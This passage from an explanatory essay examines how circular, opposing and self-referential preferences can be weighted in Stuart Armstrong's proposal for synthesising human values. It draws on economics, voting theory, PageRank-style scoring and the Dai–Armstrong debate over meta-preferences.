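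|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.5 and −1 | 0.4 and 0.25 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 and +1 | 0.75 and 0.75 | No solution |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −2 and −2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | Three solutions |

In the second row, each weight must be 0.5 more than the other, which is impossible. Applying the wishes repeatedly takes both from 0.5 to 1, 1.5, 2 and so on without end.

Economists found the same equations when studying people who care about one another's happiness. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) give David Pearce's example of two people who each have a utility equal to 1 plus the other's. No pair of utilities satisfies both equations. In another example, each person's utility is something of their own plus twice the other's. These equations have exactly one solution, but in it, giving either person more of what they enjoy makes both worse off. Pearce pointed out that no plausible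 process of adjustment would reach this solution, since a small loss to one person would cause a bigger loss to the other, and the losses would keep growing.

Preferences behave the same way. If two wishes start at 0.5 and endorse each other at 0.99, each ends at 50, a hundred times its starting weight. At 1.01, the solution is −50 for each. Someone who can't tell whether an endorsement is 0.99 or 1.01 therefore can't tell whether the wish should dominate all the others or count heavily against itself.

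### When a solution exists

The same method works for any number of preferences. Let b be the list of starting weights and w the list of final weights. Let E be a table in which the entry in row i and column j says how far preference j endorses preference i. For each preference, Ew multiplies every weight by the matching endorsement and adds up the results. The fixed point must satisfy

w = b + Ew

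Whether it has a solution depends on the eigenvalues of E. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of weights, not all zero, is multiplied by exactly λ when E is applied to it. Three facts follow from standard algebra:

- There is exactly one solution for every possible b if and only if 1 is not an eigenvalue. If 1 is an eigenvalue, there is either no solution or an infinite number.
- Repeated application reaches the solution from every starting point if and only if every eigenvalue, including any complex ones, is smaller than 1 in absolute size.
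- If no endorsement is negative and repetition converges, no final weight is negative, because each round only adds support.

If preferences form a single circle, repetition converges when the product of all the endorsements around the circle is between −1 and 1, and exactly one solution exists unless the product is 1. The ambitious man's product is 0.5, so repetition converges. For the father, the priest and the therapist, the product is −1, so there is exactly one solution. It gives each a weight of 1/2, but repetition starting from their full weights never reaches it.

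A cruder check, which works for any arrangement, is to add up the sizes of all the endorsements each preference receives, ignoring minus signs. If every total is below 1, there is one solution, and repeating the calculation converges on it. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses conditions of this kind, called dominant-diagonal conditions, to study when people who care about each other's utilities have definite preferences about who gets what. It also shows that the theory extends to infinitely many people, such as an endless line of generations.

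Miles Kimball's model of a family, which Bergstrom revisits, shows how circular concern can produce definite weights. Suppose each generation adds 0.4 of its parents' utility and 0.4 of its children's to the satisfaction it gets from its own consumption. The two numbers add up to less than 1, so the system has a solution, and finding it doesn't require deciding which generation comes first. People care half as much about their parents' and children's consumption as about their own, a quarter as much about their grandparents' and grandchildren's, and so on.

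This is encouraging for the woman's wishes, which form a much smaller circle. Solving their equations gives 63.3 for religion and 66.7 for upbringing. Unfortunately, this roughly doubles the weight of both wishes, which can change her decision. Suppose she could also spend Sunday walking with a friend, an option with weight 62 that is unrelated to either wish. Lunch would have 54 points if neither wish supported the other and 57 with the averaged weights, so she would go for the walk in both cases. With the solved weights, lunch has 66.7 and the fast 65.3, so both beat the walk.

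The religious wish has 63.3 points. Thirty are its own, 17.5 come directly from her concern for her upbringing, and the other 15.8 are echoes, meaning support that has already been around the circle at least once. Echoes make sense in a family, because if a mother cheers up when her son is happy, and he cheers up because she has, two people really do feel better. But nothing comparable happens to the woman when a computer passes points between two of her wishes, so these 15.8 points look artificial on the second test.

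A defender of the equations could reply that she asked for the echoes. She wants her religious preferences to count for more, and how much more depends on this wish's final weight. If the wish gains weight, it should have more influence, including over the wishes that support it. This reply is convincing if her endorsements apply to final weights. But she probably has no view on whether they apply to final or starting weights, and a choice she has never considered shouldn't decide how she spends her Sundays. Averaging is safer when echoes make the two methods disagree, even though its weights aren't quite consistent with one another.

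### How opposition changes the guarantees

Bergstrom's families are benevolent, but when preferences can oppose one another, a solution can include negative weights even if repeating the calculation converges. If we raise the man's initial ambition from 0.6 to 1 and change nothing else, the equations give ambition a weight of 1.2 and contentment a weight of −0.2. His wish for contentment was meant to restrain his ambition, but its negative weight makes it strengthen his ambition instead.

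The remedy is to keep weights from falling below zero, as Armstrong did in averaging. Contentment then gets a weight of 0, and ambition stays at 1. If the sizes of the endorsements each preference receives add up to less than 1, there is still exactly one solution, and repeating the calculation finds it.

With stronger opposition, the floor creates a new problem. Suppose a man's parents both tell him to ignore his two priests, and the priests both tell him to ignore his parents. Each of the four pieces of advice starts at 0.5 and endorses both pieces from the other side at −1, the strongest opposition Armstrong allows. Each piece of advice therefore loses twice the weight of a piece on the other side, which is the third row of the table above. Three sets of weights are consistent:

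| | Each parent's advice | Each priest's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Parents win | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priests win | 0 | 0.5 |
| Balance | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The balance is fragile. If the man begins the calculation with his parents at 0.2 and his priests at 0.15 and applies the advice repeatedly, his parents end at 0.5 and his priests at 0. If he begins with everyone at 0.5, the weights alternate between 0 and 0.5 forever. A small difference in where the calculation begins can therefore decide whom he listens to, even though his starting weights and endorsements treat the two sides alike.

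Averaging over orders gives all four pieces of advice a weight of 0.25, because the side that comes first reduces the other side's weights to 0, and each side comes first half the time. These weights are not consistent, since advice opposed by two others at 0.25 each should fall to 0. But they treat the two sides alike, as the man does, and leave each side some influence over his other preferences. The balance at 1/6 also does this and is consistent, so a designer who insisted on solving the equations could add a rule that matching preferences must get matching weights. That rule wouldn't help if one side started at 0.5 and the other at 0.45, because the man would no longer treat them alike, but there would still be three solutions.

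If no endorsement is positive, a solution with the floor always exists, because every weight has to stay between zero and its starting value, but there may be several. If no endorsement is negative and every preference starts above zero, there is at most one acceptable solution, and there may be none. The limit of one solution is guaranteed only for linear equations like these. In an example that Ray and Vohra take from Vásquez and Weretka, each of two people has a utility equal to the square root of the other's, so both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1.

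Adding a preference that undermines another can stop the weights in a self-reinforcing circle from growing without end. Suppose the woman's religious wish and upbringing wish each start at 0.5 and endorse each other at 1. With only these two wishes, the weights would keep growing. But her religion also teaches humility, which starts at 0.2. The religious wish endorses humility at 0.5, and humility endorses the religious wish at −1, since being humble means not setting her own faith above everything else. When the calculation is repeated, the weights settle at 1.6 for religion, 2.1 for upbringing and 1 for humility.

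But if she fixed humility's weight at exactly 0.9, the weights of the other two would have no solution. Ray and Vohra exclude such systems by requiring a single, bounded solution for everyone together and for every smaller group when the others' utilities are held fixed. The same requirement would be sensible for a synthesis, since people sometimes fix the weight of one preference and leave the rest open.

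### Scores without starting weights

One of the tools Armstrong mentioned for circular values came from the computer scientist Aaronson, who suggests in *Eigenmorality* (2014) that moral people are those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. To apply this definition, we already need to know who is moral.

Aaronson resolves the circularity in the same way as PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which treats a page as important if important pages link to it. Everyone starts with the same number of credits. People gain credits by cooperating with others, and gain more when the other person has many credits. After enough rounds, each person's share of the credits stops changing. These final shares form the principal eigenvector, which is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

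By the same idea, a preference would be important if important preferences endorse it. The equations for the two wishes that fully endorse each other had no solution, but this approach always gives an answer for them. If both wishes start with the same credits, each gets half the total.

The method yields an answer because it compares only proportions and the starting weights have no lasting effect. That is a serious fault for a synthesis. Suppose a man has ten preferences about his work, each with weight 1, and each endorses the other nine at 0.1. He also has two preferences about his family, each with weight 20, which endorse each other at 0.5. Neither group refers to the other.

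| Method | Each work preference | Each family preference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 20 |
| Averaging over orders | 1.6 | 25 |
| Solving for all weights | 10 | 40 |
| Principal eigenvector | A tenth of the total | 0 |

Each round multiplies the credits of the work preferences by 0.9 and those of the family preferences by 0.5, so the family preferences' share of the total shrinks toward zero, however much he cares about his family. The method therefore completely fails Armstrong's requirement that strong values strongly influence the result. On the second test, the work preferences end up with all the weight because of the number of endorsements among them.

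Aaronson gives a disturbing example in which 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are kind to each other and cruel in return. Under his method, the majority count as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

PageRank avoids scores of zero by giving every page a small fixed share, no matter which pages link to it. That share works like a starting weight, so the method becomes w = b + Ew again, with the endorsements scaled down. It also helps ensure the single equilibrium that Aaronson mentions for PageRank. Without it, two groups with no links between them and equally strong internal support could split the credits in any proportion.

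When no endorsement is negative, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue has a list of scores with no negatives. Allowing negative endorsements removes this guarantee. With the parents and the priests, the largest eigenvalue is 2, and its list gives the parents 1 and the priests −1. Multiplying every score by −1 produces a list that fits equally well, so the method can't determine which side is good.

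Whether to allow negative numbers is partly a moral question. Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tested two versions on computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other's cooperation. "Eigenjesus" measured cooperation from 0 to 1, so being kind to a bad player never lowered a program's score. "Eigenmoses" used −1 to 1, which rewarded programs for punishing players who behaved badly towards good ones. The program that always cooperated came first under eigenjesus, as the mathematics guaranteed, but below the median under eigenmoses. The eigenmoses winner was a program that forgives a first offence but punishes a second in a row. The program that never cooperated came last on both.

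Anyone building a synthesis has to make the same choice about whether opposition can push a value's weight below zero. Aaronson accepts that choosing between versions of his measure is a moral judgement, so no version can be the ultimate basis of morality. He adds that Google's engineers also needed some idea of importance before designing a ranking, but the ranking was still useful.

### Uncertainty about one's own verdict

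Endorsements can't express preferences that refer to the procedure's own conclusions, such as "Count this preference if you think it less than 50% likely that you will count it." A procedure with exact access to its own probabilities could not consistently assign any probability to counting this preference. If it assigned a probability below 50%, the condition would hold, so it should be certain that it would count the preference. If it assigned 50% or more, the condition would fail, so it should be certain that it would not.

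Armstrong's other candidate tool deals with such cases. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described it in 2013 in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". They started from Tarski's theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states the theorem for arithmetic, saying that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The theorem also limits probabilities, because a formula of arithmetic that defined probabilities always matching arithmetical truth could be used to define truth.

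Christiano and his co-authors therefore required a system to describe its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not necessarily exactly. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. They proved that some consistent assignment of probabilities meets this condition.

For the preference above, the probability must be exactly 50%. The system assigns a 100% probability to the figure lying between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower range around 50%, but a 50% probability to it being slightly below 50%. This is the probability that the condition is met, so a synthesis could count the preference at half its weight.

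The same method gives an answer for "Count this fully unless it already counts fully, and in that case not at all", for which no fraction was consistent. If the fraction is treated as a probability, it must be 1, while the system is certain that it is very slightly less than 1. The system is wrong about this, but *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) points out that a probability of 1 does not entail truth. Consistency here depends on the system permanently making this mistake, which is too small for any fraction to measure.

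That drawback may be acceptable in principle if it allows passing the first test on sentences like these. But the proof shows only that a suitable assignment exists and gives no way to calculate one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which cites the result, is about reasoners that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Any computer carrying out a synthesis would be such a reasoner.

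The approach also does not help with the second test. "Count this preference if you will count it" can have any probability from 0 to 1, and consistency gives no reason to choose one value over another. If two wishes that fully endorse each other had weights that worked like probabilities, both weights would rise to 1 and stay there. The limit of 1 would keep them from growing forever, but it would not justify the increase.

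### One wish stated twice

Averaging and solving both require a person's outlook to be divided into separate preferences first, and how it is divided can matter more than which method is used. For example, Armstrong's ban on self-endorsement keeps the woman's wish for simplicity at 0.4. But suppose she expresses that wish as both "I want a simple moral system" and "I want moral rules that I can state briefly", and someone gives each statement 0.2. Neither endorses itself, but each is simple, so each endorses the other at 0.5.

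| Statements of the wish | Total weight by averaging | Total weight by solving |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Three | 0.63 | No solution |

With two statements, solving the equations gives the wish the same weight it would have had without the ban, 0.8. With three, the equations have no solution, because each statement's weight would have to be 0.13 greater than itself. Averaging helps, but the wish still gains more than half its weight because she found three ways to say it. This clearly fails the second test, since she cares about simplicity no more than before.

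The designer therefore has to merge duplicates before calculating the weights. That is easy for two versions of one sentence but much harder for the woman's other pair of wishes. If everything her parents taught her was religious, "my religion should count for more" and "my upbringing should count for more" may be the same conviction, in which case even the 8.75 points that averaging gives the religious wish count it twice. If she changed religion as an adult, the two convictions are clearly separate. Her case is somewhere in between, because she grew up with the lunch but took up the fast as an adult. Nobody can tell from the weights alone how much of the support is new.

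## Preferences about how preferences should be combined

How the woman spends her Sunday can depend on whether a designer averages her two wishes over every order or solves the equations. She may have a view about which calculation to use. For example, she might not want any wish to gain weight from its own support being fed back to it. A preference like this, about how a synthesis should combine her other preferences, is called a method preference.

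Ordinary meta-preferences, such as "Short-term values are less important", change the numbers that go into a fixed calculation, while method preferences can change the calculation itself. A common method preference is the wish to settle one's inner conflicts rationally. In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong explains that his 2019 agenda had left rationality to people's own preferences about the synthesis, and suggests that building rationality in explicitly might be better.

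Method preferences are awkward because the procedure has to weigh them, and they are themselves about how to weigh. Suppose a woman's employer offers her a promotion. Her work has weight 60 and her family has weight 40. The promotion would score 0.9 for work and 0.3 for family, while her present job scores 0.6 and 0.7. The usual weighted sum favours the promotion by 66 to 64. But she also believes that the main parts of her life should count equally, however strongly she feels about each. If each has weight 50, her present job wins by 65 to 60.

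She can't settle the matter by asking which method gives better results, because the first does better if she judges results by strength of feeling and the second does better if she judges them by equal weights.

### Armstrong's two ways of revising a default

Armstrong's answer was to start with a default method and let the person's preferences modify it. In the 2018 version, a preference can endorse or oppose a method of synthesis, just as it can another preference. The default scores each method by adding up these endorsements, each multiplied by the weight of the preference it comes from. The procedure then applies every method to the person's preferences and adds up the results, each multiplied by its method's score.

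Suppose the woman's preferences give the default a score of 30 and the equal-weights method 15. The last row of the table divides the total by 45 to make it comparable with the others.

| Method | Score | Promotion | Present job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count concerns by strength (the default) | 30 | 66 | 64 |
| Count concerns equally | 15 | 60 | 65 |
| Mixture of the two | | 64 | 64.3 |

She keeps her present job, although the method that ranks it higher has only half the score of the default method. That method rates her present job 5 points above the promotion, while the default rates the promotion only 2 points above her present job.

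This depends on both methods using the same scale. Armstrong writes that the sum needs no rescaling, because one can multiply a reward by any positive number. That is true of the final total, since multiplying it by ten doesn't change any decision. But if the equal-weights method's results were out of 10, as 6 and 6.5, the method would have a tenth of its current influence on the mixture, and the promotion would win.

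Now suppose the woman dislikes mixtures and wants to use only one method. The 2018 scheme can treat "use only the best-supported method" as one more method and add its result to the mixture, but it can't stop mixing. Armstrong acknowledges in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* that his scheme always scores methods in the default way, whatever the person thinks of it.

He didn't worry about this, partly because he doubted that many people have strong intuitions about how to choose between methods of synthesis, and partly because he expected those who do to be mostly trying to help some particular value. The woman, for example, may like equal weights because she doesn't want the promotion, in which case the synthesis would do better to give more weight to whatever makes her reluctant. But he says his main reason was that fully self-referential methods had problems he wanted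 to understand first.

The 2019 version also sorts method preferences into levels, like other meta-preferences. The default method combines those on the top level, the result determines how the procedure combines those on the next level, and so on down to ordinary preferences. If the woman's dislike of mixtures is alone on the top level, it takes effect before the procedure compares the two methods on the level below. The default then beats equal weights by 30 to 15, so the procedure uses only the default, and she takes the promotion.

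So the default controls less in the 2019 version, where it directly governs only the highest level instead of scoring every method as it did in 2018. But the levels bring back the earlier problem of preferences that refer to each other.

### Why keep a default at all?

Armstrong's agenda gives three reasons for using the default to weigh even a preference that rejects it, though this seems unfair. The first is that the person may hold the preference only weakly. Suppose a man has a faint inclination, of weight 1, to let his strongest concern decide everything. If the procedure adopted his method whenever he had any preference for it, adding or removing that single point would overturn the whole synthesis. With a default, the preference's influence shrinks to zero as its weight does.

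The second reason is that letting method preferences decide how to weigh method preferences creates another reference loop. The third is that the outcome is hard to predict. Even when such a loop has a consistent solution, it may be far from anything the person or the designer intended.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Armstrong added that a synthesis has to reach an outcome, so a vague description of the synthesis isn't enough. For the same reason, a preference about method has to translate into some other way of combining preferences. "I want my conflicts handled wisely" has no effect until someone specifies what the procedure should do differently. Armstrong also said that strong meta-preferences would override his default choices, and that people without them would get the method he thinks is least likely to lose something important.

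In *A theory of human values*, a post from March 2019, he compares the default to a racing car. If he were starting a design for an AI to finish, he would begin with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, expecting the AI to change a great deal and perhaps to overrule him. He thinks such a start is more likely to turn a bad outcome into a good one than the reverse, but he offers no proof. He also admits that it is somewhat arbitrary how much weight a method preference needs before it seriously changes the method.

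A reader of the 2018 post asked Armstrong for the philosophy behind his choices. He replied that not all of them had a deep justification, and that people's own meta-values would justify how their values were resolved. But meta-values can't justify the whole default, because some of it stays in place whatever the person's meta-values are.

The rule for combining the highest method preferences is fixed, and so is the definition of a preference. Armstrong ignores judgements that people make outside "reasonable" situations, because drugs or brain surgery could get someone to endorse almost anything. If a man says while sober that he trusts only the insights he has on LSD, the synthesis will count that as a preference. But it won't directly count what he concludes during a trip, however much he wants it to. The default also rules out any demand that the final system be simple.

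Finally, the result is always a utility function, because Armstrong chose that form. The podcast's host suggested that someone might want their preferences to depend on the order in which they encounter things. Armstrong replied that a utility function can include that order, so this person would lose nothing in theory, though something might get lost in constructing the function.

### Voting on how to vote

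Committees face the same problem when they vote on their own voting rules. Suppose five of a club's nine members want decisions to require a simple majority (five votes), and the other four want a two-thirds majority (six votes). The club uses its current rule to decide whether to change it.

If the club currently decides by simple majority, the four members who want to change the rule are one vote short. If it requires two-thirds, the five who want to change the rule are also one vote short. The members' views are the same in both cases, so the club keeps whichever rule it started with.

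The starting rule matters only because the members are closely divided. If six wanted a simple majority, they could abolish the two-thirds rule, and the club would end with a simple majority whichever rule it started with. If only four wanted it, the other five could abolish a simple majority, and the club would end with two-thirds. The starting rule would matter over a wider range if the alternative to a simple majority were unanimity, because the club would then keep whichever rule it started with whenever five to eight members wanted a simple majority.

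A person can be divided in the same way between the rules "do whatever most of my concerns favour" and "change nothing unless two-thirds of them agree". The choice of default hardly matters when one rule has overwhelming support, but it probably determines the outcome when support is close.

The club's members care about the rules themselves. If they care only about results, a rule can lead to its own replacement. Suppose they are choosing between Bath, York and Leeds for a trip:

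| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bath | York | Leeds |
| 3 | York | Leeds | Bath |
| 2 | Leeds | York | Bath |

Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, selects Bath. A run-off drops Leeds, which has the fewest first choices, and York then beats Bath by five votes to four. If the members use plurality voting to choose between the two rules, everyone who prefers York to Bath votes for the run-off, and plurality voting loses by five to four.

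In "Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems" (2000), Semih Koray asked which rules would never lose in this way. He made these assumptions:

- There are at least three options. Each member ranks them without ties, and any combination of rankings can occur.
- The rule selects exactly one option and works on lists of any length.
- If everyone ranks the same option first, the rule selects it.
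- The rule treats the options alike whatever their names, so relabelling them only relabels the result.
- Members judge a rule only by the option it would select.

Koray called a rule universally self-selective if it selects itself from every finite list of rules that includes it, whatever the members' rankings of the options. If several rules on the list select the same option, the members are indifferent between them, and the rule only has to win under some way of breaking those ties. He proved that a rule meeting the other assumptions is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship selects itself because it gives the dictator their favourite option, so no other rule can give them a better one.

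In 2008, Koray and Arkadii Slinko weakened the requirement by excluding inefficient rules from the set of competing rules. They found that some rules besides dictatorships then select themselves.

If we treat a person's concerns as the voters, a dictatorship is a method that lets a single concern decide everything. But Koray's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which also uses the strength of each concern. A weighted sum selects the option with the highest total. If we then use the same sum to score methods by the options they select, no other method can score higher, provided we don't rescale the concerns between the two steps.

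This is little reason to favour Armstrong's default, because a method can support itself too easily, as with Lewis's immodest inductive methods. The equal-weights method is also a weighted sum and passes for the same reason. In the example of the woman with the promotion, each method supported its own result.

In the example of the trip, the members don't have to agree on a rule for choosing the rule. With only two rules to choose between, plurality voting and the run-off both come down to a majority vote, so both select the run-off and the club goes to York. In "Plurality, Borda Count, or Anti-plurality" (2017), Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita studied how often such agreement occurs in large groups that choose among three rules. Plurality counts first places, the Borda count gives points for every place, and anti-plurality selects the option with the fewest last places. They found that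 the choice of rules usually converges, meaning that at some level all three rules lead to the same final option.

That helps people who judge methods by their results, but not the club split five to four, whose members would vote the same way at every level. A two-thirds majority would keep the two-thirds rule for choosing the rule, for choosing that rule, and so on without end.

### A separate rule for amendments

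"Choosing How to Choose" (2004), by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, studies which voting rules last. In its model, a society will vote on proposals to change the status quo, and each member has some probability of favouring any given proposal. A voting rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Members prefer the rule that gives them the best chance of getting the results they want, so someone who rarely favours change will tend to prefer a high threshold.

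Barberà and Jackson call a rule self-stable if it wouldn't permit its own replacement. For a rule that requires s votes, this means fewer than s members prefer any one alternative to it. They prove that some societies have no self-stable rule.

This can happen in a committee of three, if we assume the members' preferences instead of deriving them from probabilities. Two keen members prefer a threshold of one vote to two, and two to three. The third member is cautious and likes a threshold of two best.

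| Current threshold | Members who want a particular alternative | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | The cautious member wants 2 | One vote is enough to change it to 2 |
| 2 votes | The keen members want 1 | Two votes are enough to change it to 1 |
| 3 votes | All three prefer 2 | Three votes are enough to change it to 2 |

Whatever threshold the committee starts with, it ends up switching between one vote and two.

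The remedy is to use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Barberà and Jackson call such a pair a constitution, and they prove that every society has a self-stable one. The committee could require two votes for ordinary decisions and all three to change that threshold. The cautious member would then block lowering the threshold to one vote, and nobody wants to raise it to three.

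Much like the amendment rule, Armstrong's default settles disagreements about method, and the chosen method then settles everything else. Separating these two steps can prevent the endless switching that would fail the first test.

But the committee also has another stable constitution, which requires one vote for ordinary decisions and two to change the threshold. Under this constitution the keen members get what they want, because the cautious member wants a change but is outvoted. The first constitution protects the cautious member. Since both are stable, stability can't determine which is fairer. Somebody also has to choose the amendment rule before the committee can use it.

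### The regress in moral uncertainty

A similar regress arises for people who are unsure what is right. Andrew Sepielli examined it in "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…" (2014). Someone torn between two moral theories needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty. If they are also unsure which rule is correct, they need another rule for that uncertainty. This regress concerns beliefs about what one ought to do, while method preferences concern what one wants, but the structure is much the same.

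Suppose that a woman is wondering whether to break a promise in order to help a friend. On one moral theory, breaking it has a value of 100. On the other, it has a value of 0. She is considering two rules of compromise. One takes the midpoint between the two values, and the other goes only a quarter of the way up from the lower. They give 50 and 25. Since she doesn't know which of these to trust, she applies the same two rules to them, and then to the results:

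| Step | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Moral theories | 100 | 0 |
| First compromise | 50 | 25 |
| Second compromise | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Third compromise | 34.4 | 32.8 |

Each step cuts the gap to a quarter of its previous size, and both values approach 33.3. She never learns which rule is correct, but her answer depends less and less on which one is.

Philip Trammell found general conditions for this kind of convergence in "Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty" (2021). The theories must quantify how much better one act is than another, and the person must accept certain other criteria, which are too weak to pick out any particular theory of decision. For any finite set of acts, the hierarchy of uncertainty then converges on a definite value for each act. Trammell also shows that weaker criteria are enough if the hierarchy can continue to transfinite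 levels, beyond all the finite ones.

A person whose theories only rank acts can't use this result. Repeated compromise also doesn't work for every pair of rules. If the woman is torn between "go by the highest value" and "go by the lowest value", the two values stay at 100 and 0 at every step.

Even when the values converge, they may do so for a bad reason. Suppose the woman thinks both moral theories are equally likely. She is 90% confident that she should average the values, weighting each by her confidence in its source, and 10% confident that she should take the lowest. The first step gives 50 for averaging and 0 for taking the lowest. The second gives 0.9 × 50 = 45 and 0, and the third gives 40.5 and 0. The result from averaging shrinks by a tenth at each later step, so both results approach 0.

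The final result matches the cautious rule's answer exactly, although she has only 10% confidence in that rule. This happens because the cautious rule's answer stays at 0 while averaging's answer falls a little at every level. If we treat the percentages as the weights of two preferences about method, the calculation passes the first test but fails the second, since repetition alone produced this result. Stopping after three steps would leave averaging at 40.5, but we would still have to choose between 40.5 and 0. A default at the top level could settle that, and here it would do less damage than an endless regress that converges on the rule whose answer never changes.

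### Accepting correction at every level

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different response in "Learning Normativity" (2020). He asked how an AI system could learn norms from people who can't state them perfectly and whose feedback is sometimes wrong. Designers usually let a system learn how to behave but set the standard for success in advance. If the system learns that standard too, it needs a further standard for judging what it has learned, and that one may also contain mistakes.

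Demski suggests accepting correction at all of these levels and treating none as final. People can give useful though imperfect guidance at each level, so opening one more level to correction is worthwhile.

Suppose the woman takes the promotion and regrets it. Her regret may show that her family deserved more than 40 points, that she should have counted her concerns equally, or that she was wrong to insist on a single method. A system using Demski's approach could learn any of these lessons, while a system with a fixed default could never learn that its way of combining the highest preferences was wrong. But one regretted decision isn't enough to tell which lesson is right.

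A limited amount of feedback can't cover endless levels one at a time, so Demski wants the levels to share what the system learns. Occam's razor, for example, is useful for judging both hypotheses about the world and ways of judging hypotheses.

Sharing makes the proposal practical, but it could also bring back the problem of the wish for simplicity. If a preference for simple answers influences every level, it also influences how the system learns how much simplicity should count. Feedback from outside could keep this in check. For example, the woman could object that her rules had become too simple, and the system could revise its preference for simplicity.

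The system still has to interpret her objection, and the rules it uses for that may be wrong. Demski wants those rules to be open to correction too, so that the system can later reinterpret feedback it has misunderstood. At any given moment, though, the system has to act on its current settings, so it still needs a starting method, even if every part of that method can eventually be revised. His proposal is also a research agenda. It describes what a learning system should be able to do, but most of the work of building one remains.

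### People with poor views about method

All of this assumes that people's method preferences should have influence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, questioned this in the comments on *A theory of human values*. He thought that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". Others have meta-preferences that are merely different but would probably lead them to different values. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, these people can't all be right.

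Dai said that he would worry less if Armstrong applied the method to someone like William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on moral uncertainty. But MacAskill tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. An AI system that followed his meta-preferences correctly would therefore have to learn to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that.

Armstrong answered the two parts of the objection differently. Where people's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. Suppose a man has read one book of philosophy and now wants to drop every preference he can't derive from a single principle. If this wish has weight 90 and the synthesis follows it, he may lose his attachment to his friends and his love of music. Giving more weight to those attachments would protect them. As for meta-preferences that are ignorant yet confident,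 Armstrong said he was already writing about how to avoid them.

Armstrong was less troubled by differences between people. Some versions of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of this kind, allow different truths for humans and AI systems. He thought allowing different truths for different humans too was only a small further step.

Armstrong thought the synthesis would probably produce something that MacAskill could see the reasons for, but that had some ad hoc features and didn't fit together as he would like. Armstrong called this the "adequate" part of the process. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he had argued that elegant and complete resolutions of human values are, like most utopias, no good for real humans.

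This is a reasonable answer to someone who complains that the result isn't the best possible, but Dai's complaint was more serious. He worried that total hedonic utilitarianism, for example, might be the true moral theory, and that Armstrong's method would devote only a small part of the universe's resources to it, which would be terrible by that theory's standard. Armstrong measures adequacy by the person's current values, so a result could be adequate in his sense and still be the disaster Dai feared.

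Armstrong replied that he was willing to add some assumptions from moral realism, which he saw as a small shift among adequate outcomes. He said he would also defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular view of ethics, though he thought it very unlikely that anyone would have them. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that a synthesis can be wrong from the starting person's perspective if it strongly contradicts what they would want. But he didn't think one could call it intrinsically wrong as long as it reflects some of the preferences that went into it.

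Dai wanted "metaphilosophical paternalism", which would protect people from their own bad ways of doing philosophy. He saw a small hope that philosophers would find a method so clearly right that most sophisticated people would accept it, as happened in mathematics and science. Otherwise, he thought, the world would need to coordinate so that competition didn't force anyone to fix their values too early. Another commenter pointed out that people would eventually have to hand control to a procedure they had specified in advance. That would apply to a better philosophical method as much as to Armstrong's default.

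Armstrong's first answer to Dai is already somewhat paternalistic. If the principle held by the man who read one book gets less weight than he gives it, someone else has judged it to be poor. A rule that ordinary preferences always outrank preferences about method would avoid singling him out, but it would also override the view of the woman who has thought for years about why her work and her family should count equally. To treat the two people differently, the designer needs a standard for telling good preferences about method from bad ones, and neither the man nor the woman gets to choose that standard.

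## When people reject a result because it was computed for them

Suppose a designer settles all these questions, and a man learns from the finished synthesis that his career matters to him more than he admits. He may reject this because the calculation is wrong, or because he objects to a machine telling him what he wants. Armstrong wrote in 2019 that the second reaction worried him more in practice than preferences that explicitly contradict themselves. He compared it to a preference for rejecting whatever any synthesis computes, and thought almost everyone has a weak version of it. He had discussed it in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* under the heading "You're not the boss of me!"

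The man might have accepted the same result if he had reached it himself. Armstrong calls this kind of preference a gratification, meaning a preference about how something comes about, such as wanting to win a game cleverly as well as wanting to win.

The self-reference here arises because the man is told the result. Suppose his career has a weight of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the synthesis computes this correctly. When he hears the number, he is annoyed and starts to play his career down, so its weight falls to 0.5 and the result is no longer correct. His preferences were consistent before he heard the result, unlike a liar-type preference, which has no consistent answer even if nobody announces one.

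A designer cannot prevent this by ordering the preferences in advance. Levels determine which preferences adjust which others, but the man objects to whatever result the whole procedure produces. The designer could include the man's dislike of being told among the preferences and compute again, but the man could object to the new result too. Hiding the result would only delay the problem, because an AI system that acts on it gradually reveals it. If the system keeps moving his holidays to suit his work, he will guess which preferences it has computed for him.

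### A number that stays true after the announcement

Economists met the same difficulty in forecasting. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can make itself false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that there can still be a public forecast that is correct after people react to it. Simon was writing about elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one behind.

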